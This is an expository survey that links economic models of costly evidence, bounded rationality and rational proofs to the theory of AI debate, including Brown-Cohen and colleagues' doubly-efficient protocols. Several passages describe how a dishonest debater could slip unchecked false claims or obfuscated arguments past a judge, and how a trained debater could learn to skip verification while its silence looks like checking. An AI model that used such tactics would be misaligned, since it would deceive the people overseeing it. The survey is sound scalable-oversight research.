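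Finding evidence or the answer to a computation usually takes more work than checking it. The arbitrator reads the garage's record for free once someone has found it. Among computations, however, the difference ranges from enormous to none. The factors of a 270-digit number take days to find and a moment to check, whereas the simplest way to check a Miller–Rabin calculation is to repeat it.

When checking is easy, the arbitrator can also change the fee. Anyone can verify a factor, including the outsider who enforces the contract, so she can pay for the factor itself. Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for hiring rivals then no longer applies. Their reason applies best to evidence that the arbitrator can recognise but an outsider cannot verify. Questions of human judgement, for which AI researchers want debate, often produce such evidence.

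In the economic models above, a rival can make a search less likely to pay, but he cannot make it harder. The insurer's search costs $30 whatever the owner says. But a debater can choose the problem his opponent has to solve. He can multiply two secret 150-digit primes in a moment, claim that the product has no factor below some bound, and leave his opponent to factor it. He may also be able to build an argument whose flaw nobody can efficiently find. A litigant uses a similar tactic when he buries one damaging page among ten thousand, but the models of costly acquisition leave it out.

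Finally, the two settings differ in what a failed search reveals. If the insurer looks for a crash and finds nothing, the probability of a crash falls from one half to one third. The arbitrator doesn't see the search, but if she works out that the fee made it worthwhile, she can draw the same conclusion. A failed search for a factor can reveal much more than that about whether a number is prime, or nothing at all. Twenty-four failed divisions prove that 8053 is prime. But if an advocate already knows from Miller–Rabin that a 270-digit number is composite, a year of failed searching shows him that the number is hard to factor without changing his certainty that it is composite.

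### Deciding whether to do the work

In the economic models, the sender may decide that the work is not worth its cost, a choice that debate theorems usually leave out. Completeness guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least c if it follows the prescribed strategy, but not that an advocate who has to pay for each step would choose to follow it.

To add that choice, let W be the reward for winning, K the cost of the honest side's work, and g the chance of winning without doing it. The work is worthwhile only if

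(c − g)W ≥ K.

A protocol can have c close to 1 and still fail this condition, either because the work takes a lot of effort or because a prover can win nearly as often by bluffing.

The condition also depends on what the other side is expected to do. Suppose a code reviewer earns $160 for each real flaw he proves and nothing otherwise. A check costs him $30 and always finds the flaw if there is one, so he checks only if at least 18.75 percent of the changes are flawed. If the programmer keeps the rate below that, the reviewer stops checking, and the programmer can then let flaws through without being caught. A fee of $3,000 lowers the threshold to 1 percent, but no finite fee lowers it to zero, because a reviewer who is sure there are no flaws would still expect to lose $30 by checking.

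In AI debate, the reward for winning takes the place of the fee. A debater may not be charged for computation, but it has a limited number of steps and must choose how to use them. When it checks one claim, it gives up whatever it could have won by using those steps on another.

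## When reasoning itself is costly

In the models of costly acquisition, the sender pays for new facts, whereas the advocate with only the number 8051 has to spend effort on reasoning. Several economists and computer scientists have modelled people like him, who have all the relevant information but still don't know the answer.

### A bet on whether a number is prime

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. He wins $2 if he is right, loses $1,000 if he is wrong, and gets $1 if he declines. In standard game theory, he should always work out the answer, however long the number is, because the theory ignores the effort of computation.

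Halpern and Pass change what the player chooses. Instead of an answer, he chooses an algorithm (formally a Turing machine, an idealised computer), which takes his information as input and produces his answer. His payoff is

u(t, a, c),

where t is the input, a is the algorithm's answer, and c is the complexity of that run, such as the time or memory it used. He chooses the algorithm with the highest average payoff over all the inputs he might receive. In games with several players, a player's payoff can also depend on the others' complexities, so he may care only about being faster than his rival.

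For example, let testing a 100-digit number cost one cent, and let the cost grow with the cube of the number's length, as it does for Miller–Rabin with school multiplication. The player can test the number, play safe, or answer "composite" without doing any work. The last option improves as the numbers get longer, because primes become rarer. These are the average payoffs:

| Length of the number | Test it | Play safe | Guess "composite" |
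|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | $1.99 | $1.00 | −$6.73 |
| 270 digits | $1.80 | $1.00 | −$1.23 |
| 600 digits | −$0.16 | $1.00 | $0.55 |
| 2,000 digits | −$78.00 | $1.00 | $1.56 |

Testing is best up to about 460 digits, and playing safe is best from there to about 870. Beyond that, fewer than one odd number in a thousand is prime, so guessing that the number is composite is best. Halpern and Pass expect most people to play safe once the number is long enough, but with these costs that is right only for the middle range. A real computer can test an 870-digit number for far less than a dollar, so at real prices the player would switch directly from testing to guessing.

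How sure a guesser must be depends on the stakes. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a version in which a right answer wins $10, a wrong one loses $10, and the safe option again pays $1. A player should guess in this version if he is more than 55 percent sure, but with the $1,000 penalty he must be 99.9 percent sure.

He also has more than three algorithms to choose from. For example, he could divide the number by 3, answer "composite" if there is no remainder, and otherwise play safe. This settles a third of odd numbers and earns about $1.33 on average, less the cost of one division.

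Averaging over inputs matters because, for any single number, either a program that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "composite" gives the right answer with almost no computation. If a theorist fixed the number and let the player pick the best program for it, the player would get the answer without having to work it out. Halpern and Pass avoid this by making the player choose one algorithm before he knows which number he will get.

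Halpern and Pass make it costly for the player to run an algorithm, but they assume he knows what every algorithm costs and can work out which is best for free. They say this assumption suits players with enough experience of the game. The prime game has no receiver and no rival advocate, although the general framework can include both.

### Games without an equilibrium

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Every finite game has one if players can randomise without reducing their payoffs. Halpern and Pass show that a finite game may have no equilibrium if randomising does reduce them.

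They use rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A player also loses 1 point for using an algorithm that always makes the same move, or 2 points for using one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well on average as randomising, and the player who makes it loses one point fewer for the algorithm. So neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

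The code reviewer and the programmer can't settle on fixed strategies either, so they reach an equilibrium only if both randomise. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the players have a finite number of possible inputs and basic algorithms.

Costly computation also undermines the *revelation principle*, which economists use to simplify the design of contracts and auctions. The principle guarantees that if players can reach an outcome in equilibrium with the help of some mediator, they can also reach it by truthfully telling a mediator everything they know. Halpern and Pass give a counterexample with two players who each hold a long string of binary digits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places. Both players win if they correctly say which is the case and each has sent at most k + 1 digits. A mediator can tell which by comparing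 the first k + 1 digits, because strings that agree in at most k places must differ somewhere among them. Sending the whole string would break the limit. Theorists studying what players can achieve when computation is costly therefore can't assume that the players reveal everything they know.

### Persuasion without new facts

When computation takes time or effort, a message can also be valuable without giving any information about the state. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret number worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits. In the standard calculation, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because they don't make any secret number more or less likely. But at one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about 35,000 years without those digits and 12 days with them.

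*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) applies a similar idea to ordinary argument. In its example, Ann believes Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She suggests Britain and the United States in 1812, and he asks her to leave out colonial wars. She can't think of another and concludes that Russia may not be so dangerous. Bob has told her no new facts. She already remembered the wars, but she had sorted them by date and place, never by type of government.

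Aragones and colleagues represent a person's memory as a table. Each row is an observation, such as a war, and each column is an attribute, such as whether a country was a democracy. The person wants to predict one column, Y, from a few of the others. A linear regression measures how well the chosen columns do this by R², the share of the variation in Y that they account for. The problem is:

Given columns X₁, …, Xₘ, a column Y, a whole number k and a threshold r, can regressing Y on at most k of the X columns give an R² of at least r?

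They prove that this problem is *NP-complete* for every r above zero. This means that anyone can check a proposed solution efficiently, but an efficient method of finding solutions would also give one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every set of 13 columns out of 100 would take about 7 million billion regressions, or more than 22 years at 10 million a second, while checking one proposed set takes a single regression.

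The proof uses a puzzle called *exact cover*, which was already known to be NP-complete. The solver is given a collection of objects and a list of groups of them, and must choose groups so that every object appears in exactly one chosen group. Aragones and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a table of data that has a good enough regression exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could find the regression quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

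The theorem concerns the hardest cases. If k is fixed at a small number, the number of regressions grows only polynomially with the number of columns. Aragones and colleagues also leave open whether a quick method could find a nearly optimal set. Ann missed the pattern because she had never thought of the relevant column, so Bob may not have searched for long to find it. Aragones and colleagues acknowledge that such unawareness is a separate reason why people miss patterns.

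In this model, people know the facts but not the patterns in them, so finding the answer now takes effort for everyone. The theorem involves one person and her data, with no sender or rival advocate. But Aragones and colleagues conclude that two people with the same data can hold different views, and may keep disagreeing even when they talk to each other.

Ann can check that Bob's pattern fits the wars she remembers, but not that it will hold in future. As Aragones and colleagues point out, such patterns may be coincidence. After Ann found an exception, Bob also improved the fit by excluding colonial wars. An advocate who can try enough columns and exclusions will often find a pattern that suits him, so an easy check doesn't guarantee that the listener gets closer to the truth.

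### Choosing which facts to show

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, gives the persuader all the facts and asks how hard it is to choose among them. The persuader has:

- a list of possible worlds, with the probability that the receiver gives to each
- a claim E, which is true in some of those worlds
- a set of true facts, each of which rules out some of the worlds
- a threshold p.

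He has to find a selection R of the facts for which

π(E | R) ≥ p,

where π(E | R) is the receiver's probability for the claim once she has learned the facts in R.

The insurance dispute shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose there are ten equally likely accounts of what happened to the car, five good for the owner (G1 to G5) and five bad (B1 to B5). He has a receipt that rules out B1, B2 and G1, a photograph that rules out B1, B2 and G2, and a witness statement that rules out B3, B4 and G3.

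| What the owner shows | Good accounts left | Bad accounts left | Arbitrator's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Any one item | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Receipt and photograph | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Receipt and statement | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Photograph and statement | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The photograph helps on its own but cancels the benefit of the receipt. If the owner needs 75 percent, he has to show the statement with exactly one of the other items. With three items he can try all eight selections, but with 50 he would have more than a million billion. Checking one selection is much easier. The arbitrator crosses out the accounts that the facts rule out and adds up the probabilities of the rest. (This is quick compared with the length of the list of accounts, but the list itself can be enormous.)

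Wojtowicz claimed to prove that the problem is NP-complete, but Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found an error in the proof. The proof used a threshold of 1, which requires the receiver to become certain. In that case the persuader can show every fact. Each true fact removes some worlds but never the real one, so if any selection of facts removes all the worlds in which the claim is false, the full set does too. Grastien then gave a new proof, also based on exact cover, that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) when the threshold can be lower. Wojtowicz's main conclusion still holds, except for claims that the facts prove outright.

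Even those claims become hard if the arbitrator will read only a limited number of facts. The owner must then find a few facts that together rule out every bad account. This is the *set cover* problem, which is also NP-complete. An honest advocate with a complete proof spread over ten thousand pages can face it too.

Wojtowicz makes only one thing difficult for the persuader, which is working out what message will persuade. The persuader still has all the evidence and knows exactly how the receiver will react to it. He has no rival, and the receiver is as credulous as the arbitrator in the earlier dispute. She can easily check whether the message persuades her. In the example, two items of evidence bring her to 75 percent, although all the evidence supports only 67 percent. An insurer with the same three items could correct this by giving her the third.

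Wojtowicz acknowledges that some persuasion is easy. If the facts are separate measurements and the claim concerns their average, the persuader can just show the most favourable ones, as Milgrom's salesman does. So the hardness result doesn't establish that lawyers or advertisers usually face hard cases.

The receiver's problem may also be hard to compute. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) covers a setting in which she commits in advance to accepting certain evidence and the sender then chooses what to present. Finding her best rule is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result closer than a factor of two to the optimum unless P = NP.

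### Paying for an answer without a proof

The advocate who has run Miller–Rabin knows the answer but can't prove it to a judge who will only do long division. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) show that a verifier can sometimes do without a proof by choosing the right payment rule.

We can try their method on a small problem: how many of the 50 odd numbers below 100 are prime? The prover reports a share q, such as 0.4 if he says 20. The verifier picks one of the 50 numbers at random and tests it. She pays him, in dollars,

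2q − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it is prime, and

2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it is not.

This is a version of *Brier's scoring rule*, a standard way to reward accurate forecasts. If the true share is s, the prover's average payment is

1 + s² + (1 − s)² − 2(q − s)².

Only the last term depends on his report. It is zero when he tells the truth, and any other report lowers his average payment. Reporting the correct count, 24, earns him $1.5008 on average. The verifier tests only one number and never confirms the count, but she can rely on it if she knows the prover has the answer and wants the money.

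Azar and Micali apply the rule to the much harder problem of counting the solutions of a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. The verifier tries only one of the formula's 2ⁿ possible assignments. Their prover has unlimited computation and no rival. They contrast this with *refereed games*, in which a verifier uses two experts to check each other.

The payment rule gives a prover little reason to compute carefully when computation costs something, because a small error barely lowers the payment. A prover who doesn't count can report 25, exactly half, and receive $1.50 every time. Counting would earn him only 0.08 cents more on average. If the work costs him $1, the verifier must multiply all her payments by at least 1,250 to make counting worthwhile, which raises the average payment to about $1,876. For a formula with 100 variables, a count that is wrong by one lowers the payment by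 less than a dollar divided by 10⁵⁹.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) therefore considers a lazy prover, who gives the correct answer only if it pays enough more than a wrong one. The *utility gap* is the payment a prover loses by misreporting, and it must cover the cost of the computation.

A gap that is large enough for one question may not be enough when the prover has many questions waiting. If counting takes an hour and guessing takes a second, he can collect $1.50 for each of 3,600 guesses in the time it takes to count once. Stricter versions of rational proofs require honest work to pay best even when he can use the time saved by guessing to answer other questions. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, studies *rational arguments*, which need to work only against provers who want to maximise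 their reward and have limited computation.

Azar and Micali's original method removes the need for evidence but assumes the prover can find the answer without effort. Other versions account for the effort of computation, but they still involve only one prover.

### Two provers who pay for their work

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, criticise Azar and Micali's method for assuming that the prover gets the exact answer without effort. They propose a rival method in which a verifier gives the same program to two provers, who each pay for the computation they do.

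Each prover runs the program and privately reports the answer, the running time and a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the full record of the computation. If the reports match, the verifier pays each a modest fee. If they differ, she asks for hashes of smaller and smaller parts of the record to decide who is right. She pays a winner much more than the usual fee and a loser nothing.

For example, suppose the work costs $10, the usual fee is $15 and the winner's reward is $100. Two honest provers make $5 each. They would make $15 each if they both submitted the same invented report, but then either could do the work, report the truth and make $90 instead. If one prover is honest, the other gets nothing by inventing an answer. Kong and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is for both provers to compute honestly, provided the provers can't make a binding agreement to share the rewards. In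 that equilibrium, the verifier only has to compare the two reports.

Having someone who can object is not enough to get this result. Kong and colleagues also discuss TrueBit, a system in which one user posts an answer with a deposit and others may challenge it. In TrueBit's equilibrium, users sometimes skip the work and report at random. Kong and colleagues avoid this by paying both provers to do the whole computation, so the work is done twice.

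Their provers must compute the answer themselves, but neither needs to know in advance where the other's report goes wrong, because the verifier finds the disagreement by questioning them. The verifier also gives them a program that is certain to produce the answer, whereas an AI debater may first have to work out how to approach the problem.

### Bounded rationality in AI debate

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists open problems about debaters with limited reasoning. The institute's researchers note that much work on AI alignment represents these limits as constraints on computation, and ask whether other formal models of *bounded rationality* would give the debate game different equilibria. They also ask how to represent one system being "more capable" than another, and recommend studying cases where both the human and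 the AI system are limited but the human is much more limited. Another open problem is how debate works when AI systems choose strategically what to reveal, and under what assumptions it then fails.

The choice of formal model can affect whether a debater checks a claim. Suppose he needs 800 steps to refute the claim if it is false. If he has a limit of 1,000 steps and nothing else to use them on, he will check it. If each step reduces his reward, he checks only when the reward is large enough and the claim is likely enough to be false. His rival can then occasionally make a false claim that goes unchecked.

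A completeness theorem holds whatever the rival does, so it can avoid the problem of missing equilibria. But predicting how trained debaters will behave requires knowing which strategies they will settle on, and Halpern and Pass's examples show that there may be no equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass also outline a third possibility, which they had not yet developed into a full theory. A player would start with a few algorithms that he understands, and one of his options would be to think, which might give him new algorithms or better estimates of what the existing ones can do. This would fit a debater who suspects a flaw but has no method for finding it. Halpern and Pass point out that it is then unclear what "the best decision" means, because the player may not have worked out the probabilities and payoffs he needs to compare his options.

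Which model fits an AI debater depends partly on how its developers train it. A fixed limit on the length of its reasoning works like the limit of 1,000 steps. If the developers also penalise long reasoning, each step lowers the debater's reward, and it may learn to stop checking claims that are usually true.

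## Doubly-efficient debate: limiting what the honest side must compute

For a long time, complexity theorists limited only the verifier's computation, and the original theory of AI debate followed the same rule.

### Provers with unlimited computation

That theory concerns *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The definition doesn't limit time, and even a small memory allows a very long computation. A memory of 100 bits can hold 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns, so a machine may run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats one, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

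In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover with unlimited computation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that the verifier can also do this by judging a debate between two such provers.

A debate can settle such a long computation. Suppose A claims that the 100-bit machine prints "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and B denies it. A tells the judge what the memory contains at the halfway point. B says which half of the computation contains a mistake, and A then describes the memory at the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge, who has read about 10,000 bits, runs it herself.

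The honest side has a much harder job. In the first round, A must know what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps, which would take 20 trillion years to compute at a billion steps a second. An honest B needs the same knowledge to say which half is wrong. The theorists assumed that A and B had this knowledge.

Shamir's method needs only one prover, but it translates the computation into polynomials and checks their values at random points. Nobody can translate a person's judgement in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. The debate above still works when its last remaining step is a question to a person. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, this limitation of Shamir's method led researchers to add a second prover.

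### Provers without magic

In one family of proofs, complexity theorists named the honest prover Merlin, after the magician, and gave him unlimited computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, instead required the honest prover to work efficiently and called it a "muggle", J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magical powers.

Cryptographers had already limited how much the honest prover could compute, but they often gave him a secret to make up for it, such as the factors of the number in question. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this is reasonable when the prover made the number himself, but not when somebody else sends it to him, which is the situation they study. Their client sends a calculation from a weak computer to a stronger one and wants to check the result without repeating the work. The client needs a check because the result may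 be made up. A volunteer in the online search for Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two), for example, could report that his range contains none without having looked.

In their main result, the prover's time is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's time depends mostly on the length of the input and the computation's *depth*, the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes a billion multiplications, but they can all happen at once, and ten rounds of adding the products in pairs finish the calculation. The verifier's work therefore grows roughly with the number of entries in the tables, here two million. If every operation needs the result of the one before, the method doesn't reduce the verifier's work.

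A false claim still fails no matter how much computation a dishonest prover uses. But the method relies on polynomials, so it can't handle questions of human judgement.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) takes a different approach, called *refereed delegation*. A client gives the same computation to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the version with two servers. Each server records the computer's memory after every step and can send the client a fingerprint (hash) of any of these records.

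Suppose the computation takes 1,024 steps, and the servers' records match up to step 699 and differ from step 700 on. The client asks both servers for the fingerprint at step 512. The fingerprints match, so she asks about step 768, where they differ. She then asks about steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After these ten halvings, she knows that the servers agree after step 699 and disagree after step 700. She runs step 700 herself to see which server is right. A computation of a million steps takes her 20 halvings, and one of a billion takes 30.

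The client's questions locate the disagreement between the servers, so the honest server only has to do the computation and report what it found, without looking for its rival's mistake. Kong and colleagues' payment scheme uses the same kind of search, but it gives the servers a reason to be honest, whereas Canetti and colleagues assume that one of them is.

A server with unlimited computation could find two different memories with the same fingerprint and switch between them, so *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) claims security for this protocol only against servers with limited computation. The paper also describes Quin, a prototype that applies the method to Windows programs. Canetti and colleagues tested it on real cloud servers.

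### A limited honest side and an unlimited liar

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest side in AI debate as Goldwasser and colleagues had done for a single prover. Their definition describes a debate by three quantities, P, V and q:

- The strategy that the protocol prescribes for each prover takes at most P steps.
- The verifier takes at most V steps.
- The verifier asks the human-judgement oracle at most q questions.

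Completeness and soundness must hold even against an opponent with unlimited time. In the 2018 theory, V was polynomial in the size of the problem and P had no limit. A debate is *doubly efficient* if P is polynomial too, V is linear in the size of the problem and the length of a question to a person, and q grows more slowly than the problem, or ideally not at all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. More precisely, the honest side can win with a limited amount of computation, while a dishonest side is unlikely to win however much it computes.

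### One line of the transcript

The judge in the opening example wasn't willing to do the nineteen multiplications of the Miller–Rabin test for 8051. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest protocol lets her use the test while doing only one of them:

1. A writes a *transcript*, which records every step of the computation.
2. B names one line that he says is wrong, together with the earlier lines that it uses.
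3. The judge reads only those lines and redoes the step. A wins if it is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

Suppose A falsely claims that 8051 passes the test with base 2. He needs a final remainder of 1 or 8050, but the true one is 460. After ten squarings the remainder is 6881. Squaring that leaves 230, and the last doubling gives 460. A writes 4026 instead of 230, because doubling 4026 gives 8052, which leaves a remainder of 1.

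B runs the test himself, gets 230 where A wrote 4026, and names that line. The judge squares 6881, divides by 8051, and sees that A is wrong. B must not name the next line, because A doubled 4026 correctly.

If A instead truthfully claims that 8051 fails the test, he writes nineteen correct lines, and B loses no matter which line he names. The advocate who knew that 8051 was composite but couldn't produce a factor can now win.

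Some lines may record a person's judgement. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives the AI systems a review plan that excludes any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each study, A records what he predicts a person would say about its methods. If B disputes a prediction, the judge asks a person about that study only.

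Theorem 5.3 of the 2023 paper bounds the work required for a computation of T steps in which questions to people have length l. The honest side needs O(T log T) steps and the judge needs O(l log T), where O means "up to a constant factor". The number of human questions is constant. The log T factor reflects the number of digits needed to write down a position in the transcript. If the computation grows from a thousand steps to a million, the judge reads slightly longer line numbers but still asks a person at most one question.

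This result requires a judge that can read selected lines and skip the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this in their definition of *cross-examination*, which also lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. With a language model, developers can get the same effect by removing earlier messages from the text it reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a similar theorem without cross-examination, using the halving method. The judge then needs O(S log T) steps, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

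### Why B need only redo the work

Finding a flaw in an argument can be much harder than making the argument. The transcript protocol avoids this difficulty because the instructions and the question together determine every line of the correct transcript, whereas the insurer had no correct list to compare with the room full of repair bills. B follows the instructions, compares his transcript with A's, and names the first line that differs. That line must be wrong because all the earlier lines match his own. B only has to do the computation and the comparison, however clever the lie is.

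But the computation must be short enough for B to repeat. If the instructions are to factor a number, and the number is long enough, neither side can carry them out. The theorem still holds, but T is too large for it to be useful.

### What the second prover adds

Chen and colleagues argue that debate relies on questionable assumptions. The two AI systems must have the right incentives to debate and equal computational abilities, and one of them must be truthful. They therefore look for ways to use a single prover.

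In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, so the two sides don't need equal abilities. But the honest side does need enough computation to do the work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, illustrates this need with Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws that gave him more power than the legislators who passed them realised. Catching him would have taken someone with equal legal skill. The theorem also depends on one side being truthful, because if A's transcript contains an error and B names a correct line instead, the judge accepts A's answer.

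A single prover cannot always replace two debaters. Suppose a computation uses people's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A lone prover can reverse the result by changing one answer, and a judge who checks 100 answers at random will miss the change nine times out of ten. In a debate, B names the changed answer and the judge checks only that one. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, because of cases like this, no single-prover method works for all computations with an oracle.

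Chen and colleagues' methods work for computations that are *robust*, meaning the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose a computation asks people 10,000 questions, and changing any 1 percent of the answers doesn't change the result. A prover must then falsify more than 100 answers to reverse the result, and 300 random checks will catch him at least 95 percent of the time. The full protocol is more complicated because the prover could also lie about which questions the computation asks. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer is unreliable.

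### When people give different answers

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this by letting the oracle answer "yes" with some probability that depends on the question. There is then no single correct transcript for B to compare with A's, so they change the protocol. In each round:

1. A states the probability p that the next entry is "yes", given the entries so far.
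2. A and B each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
3. If the result is at most p, the entry is "yes".
4. B can stop the debate by disputing p. The judge then puts the question to people r times, and A loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from p.

For example, A might say that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 0.75. If A chooses 0.62 and B chooses 0.81, the sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. If either prover chooses at random, the result is random too, so the other can't control it. If B never stops the debate, the last entry decides the outcome and the judge asks no questions.

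The judge can't detect very small errors in A's probabilities, and these may add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, the *Lipschitz constant*, that limits their effect. If O is the true oracle and O′ is any other, then

|Pr(result is "yes" with O) − Pr(result is "yes" with O′)| ≤ K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of "yes" on any question.

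Suppose a computation uses people's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. If it outputs one of the answers at random, K is 1, because changing each answer's probability of being "yes" by one percentage point changes the output's probability of being "yes" by at most one point. If it outputs "yes" only when all 100 answers are "yes", K is 100. In that case, lowering each answer's probability of being "yes" from 100 to 99 percent lowers the output's probability from 100 to about 37 percent.

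The table shows how the costs of the three protocols grow.

| Protocol | Honest side's steps | Judge's steps | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Transcript with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random human answers, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

### Twenty million answers to one question

The last entry in the table conceals a large constant. In the protocol for random answers, the judge settles a dispute by collecting

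r = 192 × d² × log 100

answers to the same question, where d is 150K, rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. She then rules against A if his probability is off by 1/600 or more.

Anyone could carry out the whole computation by asking each of its questions once, so with these constants a disputed debate saves human effort only if the computation contains more than about 20 million questions. If K is 100, the threshold rises to 199 billion.

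These constants belong to the proof and aren't a recommendation for training. With d = 150K, errors in A's probabilities that escape detection change the result's probability by less than 1/150. If the true probability of "yes" is at least 2/3, an honest A wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634.

One factor of 49/50 allows for errors in A's estimates, and the other allows for the judge drawing an unlucky sample. The theorem states only that completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the honest side's chance of winning to 99 percent.

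The proof also works with much smaller constants. If we set d to 10K and bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound, r falls to about 15,000 for K = 1. The same argument then gives completeness of about 0.54 and soundness of about 0.48, so the verifier is still more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust when in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version focuses on whether the debate reaches the right verdict and measures time only by the number of oracle queries.

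### Predicting what people would say

The theorems limit the honest side's computation but assume it has some knowledge it didn't have to compute. In training, the provers have to predict what people would say, but the proofs assume these predictions are as good as asking them.

Even rare prediction errors can make an honest prover lose. Suppose a computation contains 1,000 human questions with fixed answers, and an honest A predicts each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. A gets all 1,000 right in only 37 percent of debates. In the rest, B wins if it finds a wrong prediction, even if A's final answer is true and the error didn't affect it. If both provers make the same wrong prediction, B won't dispute it, so the judge won't put the question to a human.

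Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems' abilities here, and leave open whether the provers could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately right. *Refereed Learning* (2025) makes a similar assumption explicitly. It studies a learner who judges the quality of AI models with help from two competing provers, one of whom is honest. The provers' advantage may be computing power, access to the truth, knowledge of the models, or any combination. The definition therefore covers both the economists' informed sender and a prover who has to compute.

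### Who finds the witness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions that have witnesses. For these, A first presents a witness, such as a plan with a justification for every step, and the debate is then about whether the witness passes the check.

The theorem's count of the honest side's steps begins only once that side has the witness. If the question is whether a 270-digit number is composite and the witness is a factor, the count excludes the ten days of computing spent finding the factor. Kong and colleagues noticed the same omission in earlier work on proofs with a single prover, where the time to find the witness could grow faster than any polynomial.

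Without this help, an honest A may lose even when the true answer is "yes". An honest B doesn't need it, because he only has to check the witness that A presents.

### Steps that cost nothing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe debate as a game. A's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts "yes", and B's is one minus that probability. If the true answer is "yes", A can secure a payoff of at least c by following the protocol. A therefore gets at least c in any equilibrium, so the verifier reaches the true answer with at least that probability.

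These payoffs include no penalty for computing. If each step carried one, the honest side might prefer to do less work, like the reviewer who stops checking code because flaws are rare.

This matters most after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the AI systems then debate without a human judge, and that users trust A's answer unless B objects. If B has learned to skip the work, users can't tell its silence from that of a debater that checked every line.

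### A transcript that people could check

The protocols also require a full transcript in which a person could judge every step. No person has to read it all, but A has to produce it and B has to go through it. An AI system may reach an answer in a way that it can't break down into such steps.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a partial answer based on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis covers human judgement, a version of the AI system's computation in human-sized steps must exist and be at most polynomially longer. The post acknowledges that this could still be far too long. If the AI system takes 1,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, the transcript has a billion lines. In the post's example, the human version is as long as all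 of a language model's training data, while the model solves the same problem with much quicker methods of its own.

The steps must also show that the answer is true. A person could check any single multiplication inside a neural network, but a transcript of those multiplications would prove only that the network gave a certain answer. A must instead follow a procedure that people already have reason to trust.

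To shorten the transcript, A could argue in large steps and break one down only when B disputes it. However, this can fail when B knows one step is wrong but can't tell which.

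## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

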